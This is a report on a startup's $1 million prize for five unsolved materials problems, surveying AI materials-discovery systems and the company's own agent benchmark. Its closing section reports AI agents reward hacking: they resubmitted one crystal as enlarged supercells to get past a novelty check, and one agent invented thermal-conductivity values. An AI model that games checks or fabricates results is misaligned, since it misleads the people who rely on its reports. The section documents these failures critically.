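# The $1 Million Discovered Materials Prize for AI on Five Unsolved Materials Problems

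## What has Discovered Materials offered, and to whom?

Discovered Materials, a San Francisco startup that uses AI to search for new chip materials, has offered $200,000 for a solution to each of five open problems in materials science, or $1 million in all. Its founders hope the prize will show whether AI models are getting better at this kind of science. The technology news site TechCrunch reported the offer on 5 November 2026. The list of problems comes from *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI* (Schock, 2026), a short German article written with AI tools that summarises TechCrunch's report.

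The coverage suggests that anyone can win. Schock reports that the company cares little whether a professor or an AI laboratory finds the answer, and the money goes "to anyone who can" in the headline of Business Today's *Scientists couldn’t solve these problems for years* (2026). Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million* (2026) gives the sum as "up to $1 million", which is more careful because the company pays nothing for a problem that nobody solves.

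In Schock's account, the company wants someone to:

1. improve density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for computing a material's properties from quantum mechanics;
2. find a numerical method for the structure of the interface between silicon and silicon dioxide, the boundary in a chip where the semiconductor meets its own oxide;
3. find a method that links a material's grains, the small crystals that make up most solids, to its thermal properties, so that engineers can design better heat conductors;
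4. explain why light changes the way materials behave;
5. give a theory of high-temperature superconductivity in the cuprates, layered copper-oxide materials that carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

This wording has passed from the company through two news articles and a translation, and some of it is too loose to be the real task, so a serious entrant would want the company's exact text. Researchers publish improved versions of DFT every year, so if any "improvement" were enough, someone would already have won. Textbooks have explained some effects of light on materials for generations, such as how light makes a semiconductor conduct better by freeing electrons, so the fourth problem presumably concerns something harder.

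An advisory board of researchers from universities in several countries wrote the questions. Schock names one member, Felipe da Jornada, a professor of materials science and engineering at Stanford. He, Binghai Yan, Xiao-Liang Qi and others had already written *QMBench* (2025), a set of research tasks that tests whether AI systems can apply condensed matter physics, and tools such as DFT, to quantum materials.

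Advaith Sridhar, the company's chief executive, wants to use the five problems to measure AI progress. The problems stay the same while the models change, so entries submitted over the months and years should show how much the models have improved. The baseline is low, because the company let leading models work on each problem for several days before the announcement and, by his account, they made almost no progress. To judge the models by the entries, he would also need to know how much of each entry came from a model and how much from a person, but the coverage doesn't mention any requirement for entrants to disclose this.

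### The company and its business

Sridhar and his co-founder, Akash Ramdas, met more than a decade ago as students at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. Ramdas earned a doctorate in materials science at Stanford and has worked for about eleven years on materials for semiconductor chips, particularly interconnects, the microscopic wires that join a chip's parts. Sridhar studied AI at Carnegie Mellon University and then built AI agents and video models at two startups, Persona AI and Luma Labs.

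The pair went through the spring 2026 batch of Y Combinator, a Californian investor that funds new companies in groups and coaches them for a few months. Its directory lists them as a team of two under the name Matforge, apparently the company's earlier name. The entry credits Ramdas with interconnect materials that Intel and TSMC, two of the largest chip makers, have put on their roadmaps. Companies use these entries to promote themselves, and this one doesn't name the materials.

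On 10 August 2026 the company announced a $9 million seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares), according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). Lightspeed India Partners led the round. The other investors included Y Combinator, Peak XV Partners and several individuals, among them Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham.

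Discovered Materials is looking for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could make stacked computer chips easier to cool. A graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, now gives off about 140 watts per square centimetre, by the company's figure. An electric hotplate at full power gives off less than 10. Much of the energy goes into moving data between the chips that store it and the chips that compute with it. Manufacturers would like to shorten that distance by stacking the two on top of each other. *Material Discovery Bench*, a page on the company's own research, estimates that this could cut the energy used for each bit by a factor of ten to a hundred. But a stack is hard to cool, because heat from the inner layers has to escape through the insulating material around them, and the usual insulators conduct heat badly.

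Entrepreneur India's *Discovered Materials Raises USD9 Mn Seed Round* (2026) describes AI agents that propose materials, working through thousands of hypothetical ones a day, and physics simulations that then assess each candidate's stability and its electrical and thermal properties. The company plans to patent good candidates and license them to chip makers.

Discovered Materials may well have made the progress it claims, but so far the claim rests on the company's word. Ramdas said in August, in a statement quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Discovered Materials Raises $9 Million Seed Funding*, that in three months the company had made thermal materials that "match the performance of products" on which the largest chemical companies had spent years. The full press release, published in Chinese in yam News' *Discovered Materials完成900萬美元種子輪融資，加速半導體晶片新材料的應用* (2026), identifies neither the new materials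 nor the rival products and contains no measurements of either.

Three of the prize problems are closely related to this business. Better DFT would improve the simulations that sort good candidates from bad. A method that predicts heat flow from grains would help with the property the company is trying to sell, and almost every chip its customers make contains a silicon–oxide interface. Light-driven effects and cuprate superconductors are less related to the business, and the advisers seem to have chosen them more for their scientific standing.

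### Which rules are public

No official rules for the prize had turned up by early December 2026. On the day of the announcement, Schock noted that TechCrunch's report gave no deadlines or conditions of entry, and that he had found no second source for the prize. Later Indian coverage does not supply the missing details. The table below records only public information, and the company may have written rules that it sends on request.

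| Term | Public position |
|---|---|
| Sum | $200,000 for each of five problems |
| Deadline | No date |
| Eligibility | Open to all in press accounts; nothing on company staff, advisers, or teams that share a result |
| Judges | No names; the advisory board wrote the problems, but no account makes it the jury |
| Standard of proof | Nothing on what counts as a solution, or on who must confirm it |
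| Ownership of results | Nothing |
| Money set aside | No mention of an escrow account, an insurer or an outside sponsor |

Other prizes of similar size or subject do publish such terms. The US medical research agency NIH is offering $1.3 million in its Quantum Computing Challenge, which runs in stages, and final projects for the second stage are due at 5 p.m. Eastern time on 29 March 2027. InnoCentive's *search for new materials with specific optical and physical properties* offered only $15,000 but still set ownership terms. Entrants did not have to sign over exclusive rights, but everyone who submitted a proposal, whether or not they won, gave the sponsor a permanent free licence to use the information in it.

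Ownership matters especially here because the sponsor earns its money from intellectual property. A physicist with a theory of the cuprates has little to lose by submitting it, since nobody can patent a law of nature. But a working method for designing heat conductors could be worth much more than $200,000 to a chip maker. Before showing it to a company in the same business, its inventor would want to know what that company may do with it if the entry loses.

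A full payout would take a ninth of the August round. The company said in August that it would spend the round on staff, a bigger laboratory and its AI agents, and it announced the prize three months later. The source of the money matters less to entrants who expect to win next spring than to those who may need much longer. Physicists have worked on the cuprates since 1986, and a startup with two founders and one seed round may not be around by the time someone finds the answer. Sponsors of long-running prizes can address this risk by placing the money with a third party, but Discovered Materials has not publicly said that it has done so.

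### Crystals, heat and simulation

The five problems share a few basic ideas. The first is the crystal, a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern in all three dimensions. Its unit cell is the smallest block of atoms that reproduces the whole crystal when copied side by side. Chip makers start from a silicon wafer that is a single crystal. Most solids are less orderly. A steel spoon or a ceramic cup consists of many small crystals, called grains, each with its pattern turned in a different direction. Where two grains meet, there is a thin, disordered seam called a grain boundary. Glass has no long-range pattern. The silicon dioxide on a chip is a glass, which is part of what makes the second problem difficult, because a perfect crystal has to join a material with no repeating structure.

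Heat in a solid is mostly the vibration of its atoms. Each atom is bonded to its neighbours, so a vibration in one place spreads as a wave. Quantum mechanics allows the wave to gain or lose energy only in packets of a definite size, called phonons. Phonons can be pictured as particles that carry heat through the crystal and scatter when they hit each other, a stray atom or a grain boundary. The further they travel between collisions, the better the material conducts heat. Materials with small grains generally conduct heat poorly, but how poorly depends on the grain boundaries, which is the starting point for the third problem.

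Free electrons carry most of the heat in a metal. A dielectric, or electrical insulator, has almost no free electrons, so phonons carry the heat instead. Copper has a thermal conductivity of about 400 watts per metre per kelvin, while silicon dioxide, the traditional dielectric in chips, has a conductivity of about 1.4. But a dielectric can conduct heat well. Diamond is also an insulator, and its conductivity reaches around 2,000 because its atoms are light and its bonds are very stiff.

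Discovered Materials asks its AI models for candidates above 20 that also have a dielectric constant below 10. The dielectric constant measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and a high value between two wires slows signals and wastes energy. Each candidate must also be stiff enough to survive in a chip and dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms return to their places when nudged instead of shifting into another structure.

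Nobody could make and measure thousands of candidates a day, so the search relies on DFT. The input to a DFT calculation is which elements are present and where each atom sits. For a crystal, one unit cell is enough. The calculation gives the electron density at each point in space and the total energy of the arrangement.

Most of the rest can be calculated from the energy. The change in energy when one atom shifts slightly gives the force on that atom. If all the atoms move as the forces push them, they settle into the structure the material should have. When they are displaced slightly from that structure, the forces that pull them back give the stiffness of the bonds, then the phonons and, with more work, the thermal conductivity.

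DFT is popular because it tracks only the electron density. A full quantum description has to follow every electron in relation to every other, which becomes infeasible beyond a modest number of electrons. However, DFT relies on the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons avoid and influence one another, and nobody knows its exact form. Every practical calculation therefore uses an approximation, and the first prize problem is most naturally read as a request for a better one.

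Large DFT surveys commonly report a compound's formation energy, the energy it gains or loses when it forms from its elements. Riebesell et al. (2025) point out that this figure does not directly show whether a compound is stable or whether a laboratory can make it. Even a compound with a favourable formation energy will tend to separate into other compounds if the same atoms would have a lower energy in that form. A stable compound still needs a synthesis recipe, the steps, ingredients and conditions for making it, which the calculation does not supply.

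An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as code, web search and simulation software. Given a goal, the model writes a program or starts a simulation, reads the result and chooses what to try next, often repeating this for hours or days. The software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results is called the harness. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that carries out a complex materials simulation from start to finish, a job that would otherwise need a specialist. Discovered Materials also uses its agents for an earlier step, choosing which material to simulate.

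## What has AI already achieved in materials science?

AI has made it much faster to predict which crystals could exist, but it has done less to speed up making them. Most of the work so far has been on finding new compounds.

A search for a new crystal usually has five steps:

1. Propose a crystal, by choosing its elements and where each atom sits. The traditional way is to take a known crystal and swap one element for a similar one.
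2. Estimate its stability with a fast model, usually a neural network that has learned from earlier DFT results, and discard the poor candidates.
3. Check the remaining candidates with DFT.
4. Make the compound, often by mixing powders and heating them in a furnace.
5. Measure it, first to confirm that the right compound has formed and then to see whether it has the desired property.

The second and third steps both estimate how much energy the atoms would lose by separating into other compounds. Researchers express this energy in electronvolts (eV) per atom and reject candidates with large values. They accept small positive values because some useful materials have them. For example, one form of hafnium oxide can store data in memory chips, although its energy is about 0.05 eV per atom above that of the most stable form. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor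 Devices* (2026) therefore uses a limit of about 0.1 eV per atom in a search for related oxides.

AI has changed the first three steps most. Robots can speed up the last two, especially for thin films. One robotic line can make and test an estimated 216 devices in a working day, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. Powders take longer because each attempt needs hours in a furnace.

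### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, ran the first three steps as a loop. Their system, Google DeepMind's GNoME, uses neural networks to predict a crystal's energy. The team generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals, filtered them with the networks, ran DFT on the best, and added the results to the training data for the next round. The share of filtered candidates that were stable in DFT rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

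Google DeepMind's *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with the existing databases. Many were competing arrangements of the same atoms, and only 381,000 remained once the team compared them with each other. Earlier work had identified about 48,000 stable structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objected to calling the database's compounds either "new" or "materials". In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they examined part of the database and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They would call a compound a material only once someone has shown that it is useful, and nobody had shown this for the database's entries.

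Their main complaint about novelty concerns disorder. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so chemically similar that in a hot furnace their atoms settle at random on the same sites in a crystal. A DFT calculation has to put each atom in a definite place and leaves out the effect of heat, which favours random arrangements. It can therefore produce an ordered pattern, with terbium on one set of sites and samarium on another, that looks like a new crystal. In a laboratory, the same ingredients would probably form a disordered version of a known structure.

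Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known structures. The sample was small, but they also found a sign of the problem across the whole database. False order makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types in the database, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, compared with only one of the 24 most common types in the main catalogue of real crystals. About 11% of the entries also contain highly radioactive elements, such as actinium and plutonium, which rules out most uses.

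The best evidence for GNoME is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its stable structures by the time the paper appeared. That is about 0.2% of the 381,000 on its list. Cheetham and Seshadri also accept that the method proposes believable combinations of elements. GNoME can clearly predict real compounds, but nobody knows how many of the 381,000 are both real and new.

### The A-Lab dispute

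The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was an attempt to automate the fourth step. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and the team also checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours and take an X-ray diffraction pattern, which other models interpret to identify the crystals in the sample. If less than half of the sample is the target, an algorithm proposes another recipe.

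The A-Lab team originally reported making 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They also thought the automated analysis had misread most of the X-ray patterns, often when a mixture of known compounds would explain the pattern better.

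Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* (2026), more than two years after the original paper. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title no longer includes the word. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four undecided. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, so the score is now 36 out of 57.

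The critics were right about novelty. The two sides still disagree about what some of the samples contained, partly because the A-Lab team counts a disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound. The corrected paper is good evidence that robots can make many compounds from a list with little human help, but not that they discovered any.

### MatterGen: crystals to order

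GNoME starts from known crystals and filters variations of them, while a generative model can propose a crystal from scratch, including one with a property the user requests. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, a model of this kind built at Microsoft. It works much like an AI image generator. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and adjusts the elements, their positions and the shape of the unit cell, step by step, until a plausible crystal appears. The team trained it on about 608,000 stable structures, then on smaller sets of examples labelled with a property, such as magnetism or stiffness.

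In DFT calculations on 1,024 generated crystals, 75% had energies within 0.1 eV per atom of the most stable known alternatives. Only 3% were more stable than those alternatives.

For a laboratory test, the team chose bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. MatterGen generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values, almost 33,000 in all. Automatic filters cut these to 75, and experts picked four to make in the laboratory. One of the four attempts worked, producing a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The team reports a bulk modulus within 20% of the 200-gigapascal target, based on the highest of four measurements, 169 gigapascals. The average was 158, or 21% below the target. The team prefers the highest value because the sample was a powder and probably contained gaps, which would make the material seem softer than it is.

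The compound also seems to have been known already. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* identifies it as a disordered oxide that chemists first described in 1971 and that was already in MatterGen's training data. If so, the test shows that MatterGen can generate a crystal that can be made and has roughly the requested stiffness, but not that it can discover a new one.

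Simpler methods may also match generative models for some purposes. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative models with two older approaches. One of the older approaches, swapping ions in known compounds, was better at producing new stable materials, although many of them closely resembled the original compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks.

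### Elements Claw and four superconductors

In July 2026 Alibaba's research arm, Damo Academy, presented Elements Claw, which it called the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconductors (Chang, 2026, *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*). It uses a language model to plan the search and read papers, and a separate model to predict a crystal's properties from its structure.

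Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, used an AI agent to screen about 72,000 catalogued structures. The agent selected 1,524 that it predicted would superconduct above 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero), then searched the literature for each. After a manual check, 158 were known superconductors, 385 were known not to superconduct, and 981 were unsettled. The agent used the 543 settled cases to train a second filter. Running both filters on 2.4 million crystals took 28 hours of graphics-processor time and left 68,000 candidates.

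The researchers then went into the laboratory and reported four new superconductors, all of them rich in the metal rhenium:

| Material | How the agent found it | Superconducts below |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | By varying a structure that had already worked | 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe₄ | By generating the crystal from scratch | 5.9 K |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | By correcting the structure of an entry in GNoME's database | 3.5 K |
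| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | In a crystal database, but missing from databases of superconductors | 2.5 K |

The third row supports both sides of the argument about GNoME. A compound with that combination of elements exists, but its atoms are arranged more symmetrically than in the database entry.

Li and colleagues also made Zr₂VRe₃ because the agent had predicted a high superconducting temperature for it, but almost none of the sample superconducted. They blame the magnetism of the vanadium atoms, which can destroy superconductivity and which the training data did not capture. In another test they made a compound that the agent had rejected as unstable, and it did separate into several substances.

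These experiments are better evidence of discovery than MatterGen's single compound, because the team made several predicted materials and measured the property it was looking for. But the materials are unlikely to be useful as superconductors. All four must be colder than niobium, an ordinary metal that superconducts below about 9 K. Many of the 68,000 candidates are probably not superconductors at all. In the test on the 543 settled cases, only 72% of the materials with the highest predicted temperatures were superconductors, and only 16% of those with the lowest. The second filter should improve on this, but nobody will know by how much until laboratories have tested many more candidates.

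### Has AI found anything better?

AI has helped researchers find a better material in at least one case. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a copper–aluminium catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into ethylene, a raw material for plastics. About 80% of the electric current goes into making ethylene, compared with about 66% for pure copper. A team that used machine learning to choose what to test published the result in 2020, before the current generative models existed. The review also mentions solid battery electrolytes with improved ion transport, which researchers found by screening about 32 million candidates and having experts choose among the best. It concludes that "truly generative design is yet to be validated".

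The Nobel physicist Konstantin Novoselov, a co-author of the review, has said more bluntly that five or six years of intense activity have brought no major breakthrough in materials discovery (冀, 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗？*). The same article, from the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*, also reports more hopeful views. A professor at Northwestern University thinks that developing an alloy, which used to take about 20 years, may now take six months to three years.

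A new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, and GNoME is only three years old, so it is too early to judge who is right by looking at products. Laboratory measurements come much sooner. So far they have shown a few real improvements, but a great many predictions remain untested.

Investors have funded AI materials companies before this question is settled. In September 2025 alone, CuspAI, a British company that uses generative models to design materials, raised $100 million, and Lila Sciences, an American company building AI-run laboratories, raised $235 million. Periodic Labs, whose co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, launched that month with $300 million. Discovered Materials, with $9 million, is small by comparison.

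### Why recipes are harder to learn than crystals

A stable compound can still be very hard to make. Von Rohr (2024) describes two basic obstacles: solid ingredients mix poorly at the atomic scale, and they need a lot of heat to react. The reaction may form another compound first and stop before reaching the target.

The A-Lab's work on one calcium iron phosphate shows how much the synthesis route matters. The first set of ingredients formed two intermediate compounds that were almost as stable as the target, which left little energy to drive the final reaction. The algorithm found other ingredients that formed a different intermediate. This left almost ten times as much energy for the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%.

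Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, even though DFT had rated nearly all the targets as stable. A compound's calculated stability also did not clearly predict whether the A-Lab would make it. Of the 17 clear failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. In one case an ingredient evaporated, and in another the sample melted and formed a glass. Three more failures were probably due to errors in the DFT calculations, so those targets may not have been stable.

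A model could learn to avoid such failures if it had enough examples of them, but chemists seldom publish recipes that didn't work. The A-Lab's models learned from 33,343 recipes in about 24,000 papers. A model can learn from these recipes what chemists usually do, but not which small change in temperature or ingredients would have ruined the result. GNoME didn't have this problem because every DFT calculation gave it an energy to learn from, whether or not the crystal was stable, and more calculations required only more computer time.

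Robotic laboratories can help here because they record every attempt. The A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and used them to skip recipes whose outcomes could be inferred, which reduced the search by up to 80%. But the A-Lab's 353 experiments are very few compared with the hundreds of millions of quantum calculations behind GNoME. Language models also struggle with synthesis. When Discovered Materials tested seven of them, all found candidates by computation, but only one proposed a material with a plausible synthesis route.

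### Compounds, methods and explanations

All these projects search for crystals with certain properties. AI suits this kind of search because researchers can score each candidate by its energy and then test the best ones in a laboratory. Three of the five prize problems require a better method and two require an explanation, rather than a new compound.

Some existing AI work does produce methods. Merchant and colleagues also used GNoME's calculations to train a machine-learned potential, a fast model of the forces between atoms. A potential trained on DFT makes simulations faster but reproduces DFT's errors, so it would not solve the first prize problem. Other researchers are training models to approximate the exchange-correlation functional in DFT, and such a model might solve it.

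AI is further from explaining superconductors than from finding them. Elements Claw can rank likely superconductors without explaining why they superconduct. Its training data come from standard DFT, which Li and colleagues call inadequate for the cuprates, so screening more crystals in the same way would not solve the fifth problem. Even if an agent found a cuprate that superconducts at a record temperature, physicists would still have to explain why it does.

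## How have AI models done in the company's own tests?

AI models did well in the company's tests when a simulation could score their work, but badly otherwise. Seven models together proposed more than 500 new heat-conducting insulators, but only one came with a recipe that looked worth trying in a laboratory. In a separate trial, leading models reportedly made almost no progress on the five prize problems.

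The insulators come from Material Discovery Bench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that the company published in August 2026 when it announced its funding. The company calls it the first benchmark for AI agents that search for materials to solve real semiconductor problems, according to Pulse 2.0, and built it with experts from industry and universities. In most earlier materials benchmarks, a model predicts a property of a known crystal or generates a batch of crystals in one go. In this one, an agent searches with simulation tools for about eight hours, which is closer to what a researcher does.

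### What the models had to find

The task is to find a dielectric that conducts heat well enough for stacked chips. A simple formula for a flat layer shows why the conductivity matters:

temperature difference = heat flux × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity

By the company's figure, a modern graphics processor gives off 140 watts of heat per square centimetre. If that heat passes through a layer of silicon dioxide ten micrometres thick, about a tenth of the width of a human hair, one side will be about 10 degrees hotter than the other. If the layer instead has a conductivity of 20 watts per metre per kelvin, the difference falls to 0.7 degrees. Heat from the chip furthest from the cooler has to cross every such layer in the stack, so the differences add up.

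Discovered Materials counts a candidate as successful only if it meets five marks at once, all of them in simulation:

| Pass mark | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity above 20 W/(m·K) | Carries heat out of the stack, about 14 times as well as silicon dioxide |
| Dielectric constant below 10 | Limits the charge that builds up between neighbouring wires, which slows signals and wastes energy |
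| Young's modulus of at least 20 GPa | Keeps the layer from stretching or squashing too easily when the factory polishes and bonds the chips |
| Shear modulus of at least 6 GPa | Keeps one part of the layer from sliding over another |
| Dynamic stability | Ensures that the atoms return to their places after a small nudge |

These thresholds are fairly lenient. A conductivity of 20 is about 1% of diamond's. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4, so a material just under the limit of 10 would store roughly two and a half times as much charge between the same two wires. A chip maker would accept the extra charge only in return for much better cooling. Silicon dioxide's Young's modulus is about 70 gigapascals, more than three times the minimum.

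The shear mark excludes very little. In a material that is equally stiff in every direction, the shear modulus G equals E / (2(1 + ν)), where E is Young's modulus and ν is Poisson's ratio, a measure of how much the material narrows when stretched. Poisson's ratio cannot exceed 0.5, so G is at least a third of E, and any such material that passes the first stiffness mark has a shear modulus of at least 6.7. The shear mark can therefore only exclude crystals that are much weaker in some directions than in others, such as stacks of loosely bonded sheets.

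Some well-known materials, including diamond and aluminium nitride, pass all five marks. But the best films of both usually have to be made at temperatures that would damage the wiring of a finished chip. A new material is useful only if a factory can deposit it at lower temperatures.

The GNoME and MatterGen teams both checked how much energy a crystal's atoms would lose by separating into other compounds, but the five marks set no limit on this. A dynamically stable crystal keeps its structure when its atoms are nudged slightly, but the atoms may have much less energy in another arrangement, like a ball resting in a dip on a hillside above a valley. Some crystals of this kind are perfectly usable, including diamond, which has slightly more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure. Others have so much excess energy that nobody knows how to make them, and an agent could still score points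 for those.

A simulated conductivity can also be wrong. Conductivity depends on small details of how the atoms vibrate, which are slow to calculate with DFT, so large searches often use machine-learned potentials. Columbia Engineering reports that these models can run 1,000 times faster than traditional methods but tend to distort the vibrations, because researchers have mostly compared them on how well they predict energy. A twofold error could put a material with a true conductivity of 15 above the threshold, though it would hardly matter for one at 600.

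Real samples also have defects that the simulated crystal lacks. For example, early calculations put boron arsenide's thermal conductivity at 2,240, as *Probing the Limit of Heat Transfer in Inorganic Crystals with Deep Learning* (2025) recounts, but the first good crystals reached only about half of that.

### The scores

According to EconoTimes, the benchmark counts a material as new if there is no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions. A compound that chemists have made as a powder for decades could therefore count as new. This rule makes sense for a chip maker, who needs a film and not a powder, but it doesn't support the company's description of the results as "previously unknown materials".

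| Model | Developer | Materials found per run | Materials with a plausible recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 4.0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 3.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 2.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 1.3 | 0 |

A run used between 30 and 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. One run of Claude Fable 5 contained 638 messages. So the models can sustain a long search and still find materials that meet several requirements at once, which is hard because few good heat conductors are also new and have a low dielectric constant.

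The ranking is less informative because the leaderboard gives each model's average without the number of runs or the spread between them, so the gap between 3.4 and 3.0 may be luck. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, gives more detail about its own tests of AI models as scientists. In one test, a model has to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material on a limited budget. In another, on simulated worlds with invented laws of physics, each model gets three attempts per world and ARIA reports the best. This makes the models look better than an average would, but readers know how many attempts each model had.

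Claude Fable 5's sixth place is surprising, because the trade magazine R&D World reports that its successor, Fable 5.1, topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of AI models. The score is even harder to interpret because the company credits Fable 5 with 160 novel submissions. If all of them had met the five marks, an average of 1.7 per run would imply about 94 runs, while the same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 20. Either the company ran Fable 5 far more often than Sol, or many of Fable 5's novel submissions missed at least one mark.

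The second explanation would also affect the headline figure of "over 500" materials, which the company attributes to all seven models. The company has published recipe grades for four of them, and those four alone made 505 novel submissions. If some of the 505 failed a mark, the number of successful materials is smaller than the headline figure.

### One plausible recipe

For each material, the model also had to write a recipe for depositing it as a thin film. This involves choosing a deposition method, equipment, reaction conditions and precursors (the chemicals that supply the atoms). The recipe also has to get the atoms to settle into the right crystal structure. One attempt takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, so the company could not simply try 500 recipes.

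The company used a language model to grade the recipes. Specialists in thin-film deposition, including professors, first wrote the criteria for a good recipe. The model then compared each recipe with the criteria and gave one of three verdicts. The specialists reviewed its grading and calibrated it against their own judgement.

| Model | Plausible, would attempt | Could attempt, unlikely to succeed | Critically flawed, would not attempt | Total graded | Novel submissions |
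|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 14 | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 20 | 143 | 163 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 10 | 214 | 224 | 222 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| All four | 1 | 44 | 465 | 510 | 505 |

The grader rejected 91% of all recipes outright, and the company warns that some of the recipes from Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would be dangerous to try. The grades for Fable 5 and Opus 5 add up to slightly more than their submissions. The company's percentages match the larger totals, so it seems to have graded five recipes that it didn't count as submissions, perhaps because the materials were duplicates. Five recipes are too few to change the result.

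GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 19% of its recipes scoring above the lowest grade, compared with 12% for Fable 5 and 4% for Opus 5. Sol's lead over Opus 5 is probably real, but its lead over Fable 5 could easily be chance, particularly as a model often reuses one recipe for several similar materials.

A grader like this is a reasonable way to sort hundreds of recipes cheaply. It applies the same criteria to each one and can catch any mistake the specialists listed. But it can't show that a recipe works, and with only one recipe passing, even a rare error matters. If the grader wrongly passed one bad recipe in 500, it would be expected to label about one "plausible" here even if all 510 were bad. It could also reject an unusual recipe that would have worked.

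The low grades may partly reflect the models' choice of materials as well as the quality of their recipes. The most common reason for rejection was that the recipe had no reasonable way of forming the desired crystal structure. For some of these materials there may be no such way, and an experienced chemist would have failed too. The company could check this by asking its specialists to write recipes for a sample of the same materials. It could also ask the models for recipes for films that laboratories have already made. If the models did well on those, the main problem would be their choice of materials.

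The company is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. It had not reported success by 20 October 2026, when EconoTimes published its article, and no later announcement had turned up by early December. Ramdas claimed in August that some thermal materials match commercial products, but the company has not said that any of them came from the benchmark.

Searching among compounds that chemists can already make avoids much of the difficulty. Microsoft's *Advancing AI for materials with MatterSim* describes how the company's AI model, MatterSim, predicted that one form of tantalum phosphide would conduct heat well. Chemists had made the compound before, but nobody had considered it for this purpose. A team in Dallas made it again, and a laboratory in Illinois measured a conductivity of 152 watts per metre per kelvin in the best samples, close to that of silicon. Tantalum phosphide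 conducts electricity, so it cannot serve as a dielectric, but the same approach could work for insulators.

Jürgen Caro, a German chemist quoted in the *Guangming Daily* article, makes a similar point about metal–organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals. He says chemists already have more than 100,000 structures, and that keeping those stable in the presence of moisture and impurities is more important than designing another 100,000. Similarly, Discovered Materials already has 500 candidates, and a second plausible recipe would help it more than another 500.

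### Cheating and confusion in long runs

Some models raised their scores without finding anything new, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In one early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same crystal of carbon and hydrogen 58 times. A computer file normally describes a crystal by listing the atoms in one unit cell, the block that repeats to form the crystal. Joining two unit cells makes a supercell, a larger block with twice as many atoms that repeats to form the same crystal. The company's novelty check tested only whether the block was unique, so Fable 5 could submit larger and larger blocks as new materials. Claude Opus 5 did the same thing ten times in one run.

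Duplicates are a familiar problem in this field, even when nobody is trying to cheat. *All That Structure Matches Does Not Glitter* found that only about 40% of the structures in carbon-24, a widely used dataset of carbon crystals, are unique. Standard crystallography software can reduce a supercell to its smallest repeating unit before comparing it with other structures, which would probably have caught most of the 58 copies.

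In another run, Fable 5 made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row. It had been told to report only "measured" values, which here means values from a simulation. It had also been told that the grader would recalculate the thermal properties, so a false number should not have improved the final score. But making up a number is much quicker than running a simulation, so it left more time for other submissions.

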